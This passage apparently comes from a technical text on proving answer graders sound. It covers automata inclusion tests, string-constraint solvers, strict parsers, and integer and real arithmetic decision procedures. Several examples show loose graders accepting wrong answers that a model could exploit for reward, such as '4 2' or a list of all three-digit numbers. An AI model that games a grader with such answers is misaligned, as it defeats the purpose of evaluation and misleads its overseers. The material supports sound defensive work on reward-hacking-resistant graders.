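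In *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, Hemaspaandra and Rothe study how much of Rice's theorem carries over to circuits. Trying every input always works, so the only question is how long a check must take. They consider properties of the number of inputs that a circuit accepts. For a circuit that accepts exactly the accepted errors of *G*, soundness is the property that this number is zero. They prove that every property that holds for some numbers and not for others is at least as hard to decide as all NP problems in which the number of pieces of evidence stays below some constant. Nobody knows a fast method for all problems of that kind.

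These results concern the hardest cases, but a hard case can look ordinary. Suppose a grader keeps its answer key secret by storing only the correct text's SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint, and accepts any text with the same hash. There are about 10¹⁹⁷⁸ texts of 1,000 printable characters and only about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so some wrong text almost certainly matches, which would make the grader unsound. But nobody has published two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, and a SAT solver has no realistic prospect of finding a wrong text that matches.

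The complexity class also depends on how we write the limit on answer length. A limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks in unary but ten digits in binary. We measure complexity against the length of the grader's description, including this limit. With binary notation, a wrong answer that the grader accepts can be exponentially longer than that description, so it no longer counts as short evidence.

*On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width* (Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere) studies formulas that do arithmetic on rows of bits. It proves that deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete if the formula gives the length of the rows in unary, and NEXPTIME-complete if it gives the length in binary. (NEXPTIME is like NP except that the evidence, and the time to check it, may be exponentially long.) Certifying soundness means showing that there is no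 solution, so it is coNP-complete in the unary case and coNEXPTIME-complete in the binary case. No polynomial-time method exists for the binary case, whether or not P = NP.

The jump also appears in practice. Kovásznai and colleagues wrote a 138-byte file that encoded the question of whether *x* + *y* can differ from *y* + *x* for two million-bit numbers. With most simplifications switched off, their tools turned it into a one-gigabyte formula. Raising the length to ten million bits added only two bytes to the file, but the translation failed. For a single grader with a limit of 1,000 characters, the notation makes no difference, because the classes describe how the computation needed grows as the limit rises.

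Some tasks need additional computation because recognising a wrong answer itself requires a search. If the task is to name a composite number, *x* is wrong when *every* pair of whole numbers greater than 1 has a product other than *x*. *On the Complexity of the Quantified Bit-Vector Arithmetic with Binary Encoding* (Jonáš and Strejček, 2016) studies formulas that can combine "for every" and "there is" freely. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete when lengths are written in unary, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and coNP. When lengths are written in binary, it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. We can avoid the extra search by asking for two factors along with the number.

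### Counting the accepted errors

A SAT solver stops at the first accepted error. A model counter computes how many solutions a formula has, which for our formula is the number of accepted errors. In the prime-number example, the count is 0 for the correct rule and 1 for the rule that doesn't exclude the number 1.

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) uses CBMC to build such formulas from programs, then counts their solutions. If a program contains no assertion, CBMC discards the code and produces no formula, so the paper describes adding an assertion that always fails, which forces CBMC to produce a formula for the whole program. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025) covers regular contests where developers can compare their model counters.

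A counter must count answers, but a formula often has other variables too. If the grader reads a random number, a wrong answer that it accepts for 500 values of that number would be counted 500 times. Projected model counting avoids this by counting only the distinct values of *x*.

Counting accepted errors is at least as hard as certification, since a count of zero means the grader is sound. The count is most useful for repairing an unsound grader. A handful of accepted errors suggests a special case in the code, and millions suggest a rule that is too loose. Dividing the count by the number of possible answers gives the rate of accepted errors for answers chosen uniformly at random, but a trained model doesn't choose its answers that way.

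### Three digits, or any text at all

The most common mistake in applying any of these methods is to check the wrong answer space. A grader usually receives the raw text that a language model wrote, but a designer whose task has a three-digit answer runs the grader only on the 1,000 possible integers and declares it sound.

Suppose the question is "What is 27 × 15?", the answer is 405, and the grader accepts any text that contains "405". Of the 1,000 three-digit texts, it accepts only the right one, so a designer who checked only those would find no errors. But the grader can receive infinitely many texts, and it also accepts "1405", "404 or 405", and a list of all the numbers from 000 to 999. That list would pass on every question with a three-digit answer. A limit of 1,000 characters makes the number of possible texts finite, for this grader and for a language-model grader, but 10¹⁹⁷⁸ texts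 are far too many to try.

Characters around a number can change a real grader's verdict. Gupta and Joshi describe answer checkers as extracting the final answer from the response, normalising it, for instance by removing spaces, and comparing it with the key. Xin found that one of the four graders in her audit accepted some expressions but rejected the same expressions followed by a full stop. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of that grader's wrongful rejections. These errors affect completeness, but they show that testing a grader on numbers alone leaves out inputs that change its verdict.

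If a program extracts the last three-digit number from any text, we can check the rest of the grader on all 1,000 numbers. This proves that the extracted number is right whenever the grader accepts. It doesn't prove that the text is a correct answer, because the program also extracts 405 from "It cannot be 405". The designer's description of *S* therefore has to cover every text from which the program can extract a number.

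### A strict parser in front of the grader

Putting a strict parser in front of the grader fixes this. A parser is a program that reads raw input and works out its structure. This one accepts only text made of exactly three characters, each a digit from 0 to 9, and rejects everything else before grading begins. LANGSEC, a school of computer security concerned with input handling, has a slogan for this design, "Full Recognition Before Processing!" It uses the term "shotgun parser" for the opposite design, in which checks on the input are scattered through the program and mixed with the code that uses the input.

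The parser now has to reject infinitely many texts, so someone has to prove that it does. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) describes two patterns behind input-handling bugs, and the proof has to exclude both.

One parser flaw is insufficient recognition, where the check lets through inputs that the rest of the program doesn't expect. For example, a programmer might use the pattern `^\d{3}$` to check for three digits, but in Python it also allows a line break after them and accepts digits from other scripts, such as Arabic. A safer parser reads one byte at a time and accepts the text only if it has exactly three bytes, each the code for a digit from 0 to 9.

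We confirm from the code that this parser never reads past the fourth byte and keeps nothing from earlier texts. Its verdict on a text of any length is therefore the same as its verdict on the first four bytes. This makes a finite proof possible, because we can run the parser on all of the inputs of at most four bytes. There are about 4.3 billion of them, which takes 72 minutes at a million runs a second. For code this short, it is quicker to write a proof by reading the code.

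The other pattern is a parser differential, where two parts of a system interpret the same input differently. The parser may read 010 as ten while the grader reads it as eight, following a convention in several programming languages that a leading zero marks a number in base eight. Or the parser may treat a zero byte as the end of the text while the grader reads on. We can prevent both by having the parser pass the grader only the number it has read, not the text.

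The parser must also be impossible to bypass. Some systems send an answer that fails a strict check to a more lenient grader, such as a language model. The answer space then includes all the rejected texts again, and the soundness claim must cover the lenient grader too.

Once these points are established, 1,000 runs are enough to certify the whole system for every possible text. The system is incomplete, however, because the parser rejects "405." and "The answer is 405" even when 405 is correct. The designer can tell the model which format to use, or have the parser accept a few variations, such as one final full stop, and include them in the proof.

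The method depends on a simple format. LANGSEC's *The Tower of Babel* warns that for complex input languages, recognising the valid inputs may be undecidable, and then no amount of checking code or testing is enough. For formats between these extremes, a proof assistant can help. At the twelfth LangSec workshop, in 2026, one team described a message format for autonomous agents. They had stated its safety properties in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and extracted a verified parser.

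### Inputs that are not part of the answer

A grader's verdict can depend on hidden inputs as well as the answer, such as a random seed, the time, the contents of a file or the response from a network service. Let *e* stand for all of these hidden inputs together. Soundness then requires that, for every answer *x* and every possible *e*, *G* accepts *x* only if *x* is in *S*. Running *G* once on each answer tests only the values of *e* that occurred during those runs.

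One hidden input can make an easy check long. With 1,000 answers and a 32-bit random seed, testing all 4.3 trillion combinations takes 50 days at a million runs a second. With a 64-bit seed, it takes about 585 million years.

A grader's dependence on a clock is easy to overlook because it often comes from the time limit. Xin allowed each comparison five seconds, so a verdict could depend on how busy the machine was. If the grader switches to a looser comparison after a timeout, it may accept a wrong answer when the machine is slow that it would otherwise reject. Limiting the number of computing steps instead avoids this problem.

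The result of a parallel program can depend on the order in which its parts run, as well as on its input. In an example from Kroening and colleagues, two threads update the same bank balance, and one can overwrite the other's change. CBMC finds the fault because it checks different orders, whereas a test run covers only one.

A grader that stores anything between runs, such as a cache of earlier verdicts, is even harder to verify. Its verdict can depend on every answer it has received so far, and even 1,000 possible answers can form infinitely many sequences. Starting each run from the same saved state removes this dependence.

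The simplest way to handle the other hidden inputs is to remove them by fixing the seed, supplying the files with the program and cutting off the network. Where this isn't possible, we can treat *e* as an unknown in the formula we give the SAT solver. CBMC supports this by letting a value be anything within a stated range, so one proof can cover every seed.

A finite check therefore certifies a grader if five conditions hold:

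1. We have a finite list of every input that can reach the grader, or a proof that a parser rejects everything outside the list.
2. The grader stops on every answer in the list, whatever the hidden inputs are.
3. We can tell which answers in the list are wrong without relying on the grader.
4. We have fixed every hidden input or covered all its possible values.
5. The program we checked is the one that will run, with the same settings and library versions, on a platform that treats numbers in the same way.

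The last condition can fail even if nobody changes the grader's code. Xin used a single version of one parsing component because its behaviour differs between versions. By default, CBMC assumes the platform on which its developers compiled it, and the user can set standard integers to 16, 32 or 64 bits. A proof for 32-bit integers does not cover a machine with 16-bit integers, where 65,941 loses its highest bit and becomes 405.

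## Graders of text: patterns, grammars and string processing

A strict parser can reduce the answer space to 1,000 numbers, but many graders have to read free text of any length. Soundness is then undecidable in general, even if every grader has a time limit, as the example of *T* showed. But *T* has to run an arbitrary program. A grader that only matches patterns can't do that, and for many such graders an algorithm can decide soundness over all of the infinitely many texts.

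The algorithm, an inclusion test, checks whether every accepted text is in *S*. It searches for an accepted wrong text, and the search always ends.

### The inclusion test

A finite automaton reads a text one character at a time. It has a fixed number of states, and a table gives the next state for each state and character. Its only memory is the current state. It accepts the text if it finishes in an accepting state. A set of texts is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those texts. Regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, describe the same sets if they use only sequence, choice and repetition.

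Suppose a grader accepts any text that contains "42", but only the text "42" itself is correct. The automaton with states A–C accepts the same texts as the grader, and the automaton with states 0–3 accepts only "42".

| State | Meaning | Next after 4 | Next after 2 | Next after any other character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | "42" not found, last character not a 4 | B | A | A |
| B | "42" not found, last character a 4 | B | C | A |
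| C (accepting) | "42" found | C | C | C |
| 0 (start) | nothing read yet | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | text so far is "4" | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 (accepting) | text so far is "42" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | text can no longer be "42" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The inclusion test has four steps:

1. Build an automaton for the texts that the grader accepts.
2. Build an automaton for the correct set and swap its accepting and non-accepting states. It then accepts exactly the wrong texts, here in states 0, 1 and 3.
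3. Form the product of the two, an automaton that runs both at once. Its states are pairs such as A0, and a pair is accepting if both of its parts are.
4. List every pair that the product can reach from its start. If one of them is accepting, the characters that lead to it spell an accepted error. If none is, the grader is sound.

The product has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, and six of them are reachable. One of these six, C3, is accepting. The text "142" reaches C3 through A3 and B3, so the grader accepts a wrong answer. The text "420" also reaches C3.

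If the grader instead requires the whole text to be "42", its automaton has the same states and transitions as automaton 0–3. The product then reaches only the pairs 00, 11, 22 and 33. The grader accepts only in state 2, and the automaton for wrong texts accepts only in states 0, 1 and 3, so no reachable pair is accepting and this grader is sound.

A shortest path to an accepting pair never visits the same pair twice, so if the automata have *m* and *n* states, an unsound grader accepts some wrong text with fewer than *m* × *n* characters. No formula can give such a bound for all time-limited graders. In the example, it is enough to try texts of up to 11 characters, though checking 12 pairs is much faster than trying all those texts.

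The test also works when both sets are infinite. Suppose the task is to write a multiple of 4 and the grader checks only the last two digits. An automaton for the correct set needs to track only the remainder when the number read so far is divided by 4. If that remainder is *r* and the next digit is *d*, the new remainder is that of 10*r* + *d*. The product has finitely many pairs of states, and no reachable pair is accepting, which proves the grader sound for numbers of any length.

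### What regular expressions cost

For deterministic automata, which have exactly one next state for each state and character, the test takes polynomial time. Regular expressions are harder to test. They translate easily into nondeterministic automata, which may have several next states and accept a text if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states then no longer reliably gives the wrong texts, because one series of choices for a text may end in an accepting state while another doesn't.

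We first have to make the automaton deterministic by keeping track of all the states it could be in. This can turn an automaton with *n* states into one with 2ⁿ. For example, a short pattern can match the texts of zeros and ones that have a 1 in the twentieth place from the end. A deterministic automaton for this pattern needs a separate state for each possible string of the last 20 characters, which makes 2²⁰ states, about a million.

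If regular expressions describe both sets, deciding soundness is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. But only the automaton for the correct set *S* has to be deterministic, because it is the only one whose accepting and non-accepting states we swap. A complicated pattern in the grader therefore takes much less computation to handle than a complicated pattern in the definition of *S*.

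### Grammars

No finite automaton can check whether the brackets in a text balance, because it would have to keep track of how many are open, and that number has no limit. A context-free grammar can describe balanced texts with two rules. A balanced text is either empty or consists of an opening bracket, a balanced text, a closing bracket and another balanced text. Formulas and program code have similar grammars.

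A pushdown automaton recognises such texts. It is a finite automaton with a stack, and it can add symbols to the top of the stack or remove them from the top. A deterministic pushdown automaton has at most one possible move at each step. In a visibly pushdown automaton, the character being read determines whether the stack grows, shrinks or stays the same. For instance, an opening bracket might always add a symbol and a closing bracket always remove one.

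| Accepted set | Correct set | Is soundness decidable? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton | Deterministic automaton | Yes | Polynomial time |
| Regular expression | Deterministic automaton | Yes | Polynomial time |
| Regular expression | Regular expression | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Context-free grammar | Deterministic automaton | Yes | Polynomial time |
| Context-free grammar | Regular expression | Yes | Exponential time |
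| Regular expression | Context-free grammar | No | |
| Regular expression | Deterministic pushdown automaton | Yes | Polynomial time |
| Deterministic pushdown automaton | Deterministic pushdown automaton | No | |
| Visibly pushdown automaton | Visibly pushdown automaton, same stack rule for each character | Yes | Polynomial time if both are deterministic, otherwise exponential |

Whether a grader ever accepts a wrong text is decidable when the grader is context-free and the correct set is regular, but not when the grader is regular and the correct set is context-free. The two cases differ because the test uses the complement of the correct set (all the wrong texts) but uses the accepted set as it is.

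If *S* is regular, so is the set of wrong texts. If the grader is also context-free, the product combines a pushdown automaton with a finite one, so it needs only one stack and we can write it as a grammar. To check whether this grammar produces any text, we mark every symbol that has a rule leading only to ordinary characters or marked symbols, and repeat until we can mark no more. If the start symbol stays unmarked, the grammar produces nothing and the grader is sound.

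If *S* is context-free, the wrong texts may have no context-free grammar. We can then encode the halting problem in *S*. Let *M* be a program written as a Turing machine. A configuration of *M* consists of its state and the contents of its tape. We record a run of *M* by writing down its successive configurations, with every second one backwards. Let *S* be the set of all texts that are *not* the complete record of a halting run.

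A pushdown automaton can recognise *S* because a single fault makes a record invalid. The automaton guesses where a configuration doesn't follow from the one before, pushes the earlier configuration onto its stack, and pops it while comparing it with the next. The stack returns symbols in reverse order, which is why every second configuration is written backwards. A grader that accepts every text is as simple as a grader can be, and it is sound exactly when no halting run exists. Deciding soundness would therefore solve the halting problem, and the difficulty comes entirely from *S*.

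If a deterministic pushdown automaton defines the correct texts, swapping its accepting and non-accepting states gives an automaton that accepts the wrong ones, after some adjustments for moves that read no character. Soundness is then decidable if the grader is regular. If the grader also has a stack, the product of the two automata needs two independent stacks, which can imitate the tape of a Turing machine, and soundness becomes undecidable. Visibly pushdown automata avoid this if both use the same rule for which characters push and which pop. Their stacks then grow and shrink together, so a single stack can hold the contents of both.

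Géraud Sénizergues proved that an algorithm can decide whether two deterministic pushdown automata accept exactly the same texts. For these automata, we can therefore decide whether a grader is both sound and complete, but not whether it is sound. The result therefore doesn't help with a grader that rejects some correct answers.

### Greibach's theorem

In the 1960s Sheila Greibach proved a counterpart of Rice's theorem for grammars. It applies to any family of sets that includes the regular ones, if a program can combine its members with regular sets by union and concatenation, and if no algorithm can decide whether a member contains every text. Context-free sets are such a family. The theorem rules out an algorithm for every property that meets three conditions:

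- All regular sets have the property.
- Some other set in the family lacks it.
- If a set has the property, so does the set we get by keeping only the texts that end in a given character and deleting that character.

Being regular is one such property. To prove this, let *K* be a context-free set that isn't regular, such as the balanced texts, and let *L* be any context-free set. Let *M* be the set of all texts *u*#*v* in which *u* is in *K* or *v* is in *L*. If *L* contains every text, *M* is the set of all texts with one # in them, which is regular. If *L* lacks some text *w*, the texts that can stand before #*w* in *M* are exactly those in *K*, so *M* is not regular. An algorithm that could decide whether a context-free set is regular would therefore also decide whether *L* contains every text.

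Rice's theorem covers soundness, but Greibach's does not, because a regular grader can be unsound, which violates the theorem's first condition. This is why context-free graders can appear in the decidable rows of the table. Soundness would become decidable for a context-free *S* if we could rewrite *S* as a regular expression, but Greibach's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine for every grammar whether such an expression exists.

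### Code that strips, replaces and extracts

Few answer checkers are a single pattern, because most also extract and tidy the answer before comparing it with the key. To apply the inclusion test to such code, we take each path through the program that ends in acceptance and write it as a straight-line program, a list of assignments and tests without loops or branches. We then add a test that the original text is wrong and ask whether any text passes all the tests, a question researchers call path feasibility. The grader is sound if none of its accepting paths is feasible with this test added. The number of paths can be large, since 20 independent two-way branches give about a million.

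A grader might delete all spaces, then delete all commas so that "1,000" and "1000" count as the same, and accept if the result is "42". We can work backwards from "42" to find every text it accepts. Before the grader deleted the commas, the text must have been a 4 followed by a 2, with any number of commas around and between them. The original text could also have had spaces in any of those places. These texts form a regular set. If the correct answers are "42" with or without spaces around it, the inclusion test finds wrong answers that the grader accepts, such as "4 2" and "4,2", so a model that answered with the pair of numbers 4 and 2 would get the reward.

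Chen, Hague and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Procedures for Path Feasibility of String-Manipulating Programs with Complex Operations*, turn this method into a general theorem. Path feasibility is decidable if a program meets two conditions:

1. Each test breaks down into finitely many cases, and each case puts a separate regular condition on each variable.
2. For each assignment, an algorithm can translate a regular condition on the result into conditions on the inputs that break down in the same way.

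The procedure removes the last assignment, translates the conditions on its result into conditions on its inputs, and repeats until only regular conditions on the original text remain. A product automaton can combine these conditions.

Many common operations meet the second condition, including joining texts, reversing them, replacing every match of a pattern, and anything that a finite transducer can do. A transducer is a finite automaton that also writes output as it reads, for instance to add a backslash before every quotation mark. Chen, Hague and colleagues also give a function that does not meet the condition, which reads a row of ones and writes their number in binary. The outputs that consist of a 1 followed by zeros form a regular set, but they come from the rows whose length is a power of two, and no finite automaton can recognise exactly those rows.

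The first condition allows a comparison with the fixed key "42", which is a regular condition on one variable, but not a comparison between two variables, which would need a separate case for every possible text. We can therefore check a grader for one key at a time, but the theorem doesn't cover a proof in which the key is also unknown, or a grader that tidies an answer in two different ways and accepts if the results agree.

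*S* must also be regular, which excludes many mathematical tasks. For example, the fractions equal to 1/3 don't form a regular set, because an automaton can't compare a numerator and denominator of unlimited length.

Small changes to the allowed operations can make path feasibility undecidable. *What Is Decidable about String Constraints with the ReplaceAll Function* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies programs that replace every match of a pattern. Path feasibility is decidable with at most exponential memory if each pattern is a fixed regular expression, but undecidable if the pattern can be a variable. It also becomes undecidable if the replacement can be a variable and the program can test the length of texts.

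Most graders replace matched text with a fixed string, often an empty one. Chen, Hague and colleagues observe that if all replacements are fixed, length tests can be added to a decidable language that includes transducers, and the language stays decidable. *A Decision Procedure for Path Feasibility of String Manipulating Programs* (2020) describes a solver, OSTRICH+, that handles replacement, transducers, lengths, substrings and the position of one string in another.

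OSTRICH+ builds on OSTRICH, the solver in which Chen, Hague and colleagues implemented their procedure. In the worst case, the time needed for their most general language grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. OSTRICH avoids this by allowing only operations with a single possible result, so its worst case needs only exponential memory when the transducers read in one direction. OSTRICH was the only solver in their comparison that returned an answer on every benchmark.

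### Extracting an answer with a pattern

Extraction adds a complication, because the result depends on how a pattern matches as well as on whether it does. *Solving String Constraints With Regex-Dependent Functions Through Transducers With Priorities And Variables* (Chen, Flores-Lamas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a JavaScript function that removes unnecessary zeros from a decimal number. The function uses the pattern `^(\d+)\.?(\d*)$` to split the number into the digits before and after the decimal point. The brackets are capturing groups, which save the text they match.

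The plus sign is greedy, so the first group takes as many digits as it can. In "0250" it takes all four, and the function returns "250". If we make the first group lazy by writing `\d+?`, it takes only the first zero, the second group takes "250", and the function returns "0.25". Both patterns match the same texts, but a grader with the key 0.25 would accept 0250 if it used the lazy one. With the greedy pattern, it accepts only texts made of one or more zeros, a decimal point, 25 and any number of further zeros. These all equal 0.25, so the grader is sound for this key.

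Chen, Flores-Lamas and colleagues model such patterns with transducers that rank their possible moves and store the captured text in variables. They prove that a regular condition on the output still translates into a regular condition on the input, so their method decides path feasibility for straight-line programs that use these patterns. They added it to OSTRICH and tested it on JavaScript programs built from 98,117 real patterns. It answered every question for 97% of the programs that extract text, in 1.57 seconds on average, and for 91.5% of those that replace text, in 6.62 seconds on average. These programs came from two short templates, so a grader with many steps could take much longer.

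The semantics are JavaScript's, which the researchers confirmed by running generated patterns in an actual JavaScript system. The exact meaning of patterns varies between implementations (*On Practical Regular Expressions*, 2014), so a proof about JavaScript patterns doesn't automatically cover a grader written in Python.

### Back-references

The patterns in most programming languages allow back-references, which can describe sets of texts that are not regular. The back-reference `\1` matches another copy of whatever the first capturing group matched, so `(\d+),\1` accepts "17,17" but not "17,18". No finite automaton can do this, because it would have to remember a number of any length. As *Deterministic Regular Expressions With Back-References* (2018) notes, even deciding whether a single text matches such a pattern is NP-complete.

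Soundness is undecidable if the definition of *S* can contain back-references. Freydenberger (2013), *Extended regular expressions*, proves that no algorithm can decide whether a pattern with back-references matches every text, even if the pattern uses only one variable to store captured text. If *S* is the set of texts that match such a pattern, a grader that accepts everything is sound exactly when the pattern matches every text.

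Soundness remains decidable if the back-references are in the grader and *S* is regular. Suppose the automaton for the wrong texts has *n* states. When the grader's pattern repeats a captured text, we can follow the automaton using only the text's effect, which is a list that gives, for each state in which the automaton might start reading the text, the state in which it would finish. There are at most *n*ⁿ such lists, so a search that tracks the position in the pattern, the automaton's state and the effect of each captured text has only finitely many combinations to try.

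Suppose, for example, the grader uses `(\d+),\1` and a text is correct if it has an odd number of characters. The automaton for the wrong texts has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". The captured number either switches the state or leaves it unchanged. In both cases, reading the number twice has no net effect, and the comma switches the state once. Every text the grader accepts therefore has odd length, so the grader is sound.

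This argument applies to patterns that must match the whole text and use no other extensions. The method of Chen, Flores-Lamas and colleagues does not support back-references in patterns, but it does allow a replacement text to refer to captured groups.

Soundness can still be undecidable if the grader uses a pattern with back-references and accepts the texts that *fail* to match. Suppose only "42" is correct, and the grader rejects every text that matches the pattern and accepts the rest. The grader is sound exactly when the pattern matches every text except possibly "42". An algorithm for soundness, together with a test of the pattern on "42", would therefore decide whether the pattern matches every text. No algorithm can do that for all patterns with back-references. Soundness is also undecidable for graders that reject whatever a context-free grammar can produce.

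## Graders of numbers and formulas

Many tasks define their correct answers by arithmetic, with an equation to satisfy or a limit to respect. Finite automata can't describe many of these sets of answers, but we can still put soundness as a single question:

> Is there an *x* that the grader's conditions allow and the task's conditions forbid?

A SAT solver answers this question for answers stored as bits, and an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver answers it for unknowns that are numbers. *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design as two parallel searches. One chooses which conditions should hold to make the formula true, as a SAT solver would, and the other checks whether any numbers meet all the chosen conditions.

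### Making 37 from coins of 5 and 8

Suppose the task is to make 37 from coins worth 5 and 8. An answer is a pair of integers *a* and *b*, the numbers of each coin, and the grader checks only that 5*a* + 8*b* = 37. The solver receives this formula:

> 5*a* + 8*b* = 37 and (5*a* + 8*b* ≠ 37 or *a* < 0 or *b* < 0)

It returns *a* = 9, *b* = −1, which is nine coins of 5 and minus one coin of 8. The integer solutions of the equation are *a* = 1 + 8*k*, *b* = 4 − 5*k* for every integer *k*, so the grader accepts infinitely many wrong answers. The only correct answer is *k* = 0, which is one coin of 5 and four of 8.

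If we add the checks *a* ≥ 0 and *b* ≥ 0 to the grader, the formula becomes unsatisfiable, which proves the grader sound for integers of any size. This proof is trivial because the grader repeats the definition of the task. A solver is more useful when the grader and the definition look different. Suppose the programmer reasons that at most seven coins of 5 and four coins of 8 fit into 37, and adds the checks *a* ≤ 7 and *b* ≤ 4 instead. This grader is sound even though it doesn't check for negative numbers directly. If *b* ≤ 4, then 5*a* = 37 − 8*b* is at least 5, so *a* is positive. If *a* ≤ 7, then 8*b* = 37 − 5*a* is at least 2, so *b* is positive.

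Whether a solver can always finish depends on the numbers and operations in the formula. The table is for formulas that, like the one here, need only the quantifier "there is".

| Unknowns | Conditions may use | Is soundness decidable? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integers | Addition and comparison | Yes | coNP-complete |
| Real numbers | Addition, multiplication and comparison | Yes | At least as hard as coNP, within PSPACE |
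| Integers | Addition, multiplication and comparison | No | |
| Real numbers | The same operations and sine | No | |
| Fixed-width integers or floating-point numbers | The computer's own arithmetic | Yes | coNP-complete |

### Integers without products of unknowns

The coin problem multiplies unknowns only by fixed numbers. Logicians call the theory of such conditions on whole numbers Presburger arithmetic, after Mojżesz Presburger, who proved it decidable in 1929. His method, quantifier elimination, replaces a statement about some unknown with an equivalent one without it. For example, "There is an *a* such that 5*a* = *n*" becomes "*n* is divisible by 5". Repeating this leaves a statement about fixed numbers, which a program can check. The method also works when the unknowns can be negative. *Ramsey Quantifiers in Linear Arithmetics* (2023) describes this version, in which conditions on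 remainders replace the unknowns.

*Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (Haase, 2014) summarises the complexity of Presburger arithmetic. Finding a solution is NP-complete if the formula needs only "there is", so it is no harder in principle than finding one for a Boolean formula. If a solution exists, there is one with few enough digits to serve as short evidence. For any fixed number of unknowns, the problem takes only polynomial time, which helps graders whose answers consist of two or three numbers.

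As with composite numbers, proving a grader sound takes more computation if the definition of a wrong answer includes "for every". Suppose the task is to name an amount that coins of 5 and 8 can make. Then *x* is wrong if *every* choice of *a* and *b*, both at least 0, gives a total other than *x*. A grader that accepts every amount from 28 upwards is sound, but one that starts at 27 is not, because no combination makes 27. Haase proves that questions of this form, "there is an *x* such that for every *a* and *b* ...", are NEXPTIME-complete in general. Asking for the number of each coin along with the amount removes the "for every".

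### Multiplying unknowns

Tasks about areas, squares or speeds involve multiplying one unknown by another. When the unknowns are integers, this makes soundness undecidable. In his tenth problem, published in 1900, David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

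The result carries over to graders. Let *p* be any polynomial in the unknowns *x*₁, ..., *xₙ*. An answer is a row of integers *x*₀, *x*₁, ..., *xₙ*, and it is correct if *x*₀ = 0. The grader computes *x*₀ · *p*(*x*₁, ..., *xₙ*) and accepts if the result is 0. If *p* has no integer solution, the product is 0 only when *x*₀ is 0, so the grader is sound. If *p* has an integer solution, the grader accepts the wrong answer formed by putting a 1 in front of that solution, so it is unsound. An algorithm that decided soundness for all such graders would therefore solve Hilbert's problem, even though these graders have no loops that depend on the answer and contain no simulated program.

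As with *T*, some of these graders are sound although ZFC cannot prove it. Poonen (2012) notes in *Undecidable problems* that one could in principle write down a suitable polynomial if ZFC is consistent and proves only true statements about integers.

If the unknowns are real numbers, polynomial conditions are decidable. Alfred Tarski proved this with a form of quantifier elimination, but his procedure's running time grows faster than any fixed-height tower of powers of 2. In 1975, George Collins found a faster method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides the space of possible answers into finitely many cells. Within each cell, every polynomial in the formula is always positive, always negative or always zero, so testing one point from each cell is enough.

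For example, suppose the task is to give a number greater than 1, and the grader accepts *x* if *x*² > 1. The polynomials *x*² − 1 and *x* − 1 change sign only at −1 and 1, which leaves five cells: the numbers below −1, −1 itself, the numbers between −1 and 1, 1 itself, and the numbers above 1. We can test −2, −1, ½, 1 and 3, one from each cell. The grader accepts −2, which is a wrong answer. If the grader also checks that *x* > 0, we need another cut at 0 and have seven cells to test. It then accepts only the sample above 1, so it is sound for all real numbers.

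With two unknowns, the method first cuts the line of possible values for *x* into pieces, then divides the vertical strip or line through each piece into cells. For the circle *x*² + *y*² = 1, it again cuts at −1 and 1. The strip between them contains five cells: the area below the circle, the lower arc, the inside, the upper arc and the area above. The vertical line at each cut contains three cells, and each outer region is a single cell, so there are 13 in total.

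In the worst case, the time is doubly exponential in the number of unknowns. Formulas that use only "there is" are easier in theory. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, place them between NP and PSPACE, but their exact position is unknown. Ábrahám and colleagues observe that no implemented algorithm achieves the faster theoretical running time in general. Their method avoids computing a full decomposition. It tests a sample point and, if the point fails, works out why and rules out a whole cell of points that fail for the same reason. It stops when a sample succeeds or the ruled-out cells cover the whole space.

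### Why the reals are easier

The problem is easier for real numbers than for integers because a polynomial in one real unknown changes sign at only finitely many places, so testing one point between two neighboring places gives its sign everywhere between them. Testing a sample point doesn't settle the question for integers, because a region full of real solutions may contain no integers. For example, the equation *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ = 42 has an obvious real solution, in which *x* is the cube root of 42 and *y* and *z* are 0. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found the first known integer solution only in 2019, and its three numbers have 17 digits each.

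A large integer can store the record of a program's run in its digits, and polynomial equations can check the record. To do the same with real unknowns, we would need a polynomial condition that all integers satisfy and no other real numbers do. No such condition exists, even if we allow "for every" and "there is". The real values of *x* that satisfy a condition of this kind always form finitely many points and intervals, but the integers are infinitely many separate points.

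Soundness becomes undecidable for real numbers too if the conditions can include the sine function, because sin(π*x*) is 0 exactly when *x* is an integer. Poonen reports that Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie found a decision procedure for real arithmetic with exponentials, assuming Schanuel's conjecture is true. This unproved conjecture in number theory rules out accidental equalities between numbers built with exponentials.

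A solver for real numbers can sometimes certify a grader of integers. If no real numbers satisfy the formula, no integers do, so the grader is sound. The coin grader with the checks *a* ≤ 7 and *b* ≤ 4 can be certified this way, because its proof doesn't depend on *a* and *b* being integers. If the solver does find real numbers that satisfy the formula, they may not be integers, so they may not be an answer anyone can submit.

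### Floating point and tolerance

Computers usually store a number in 32 or 64 bits, so a grader that takes a fixed count of such numbers can receive only finitely many different answers. If the grader also has a time limit, its soundness is decidable. But a proof about ideal integers or real numbers may not hold for the program.

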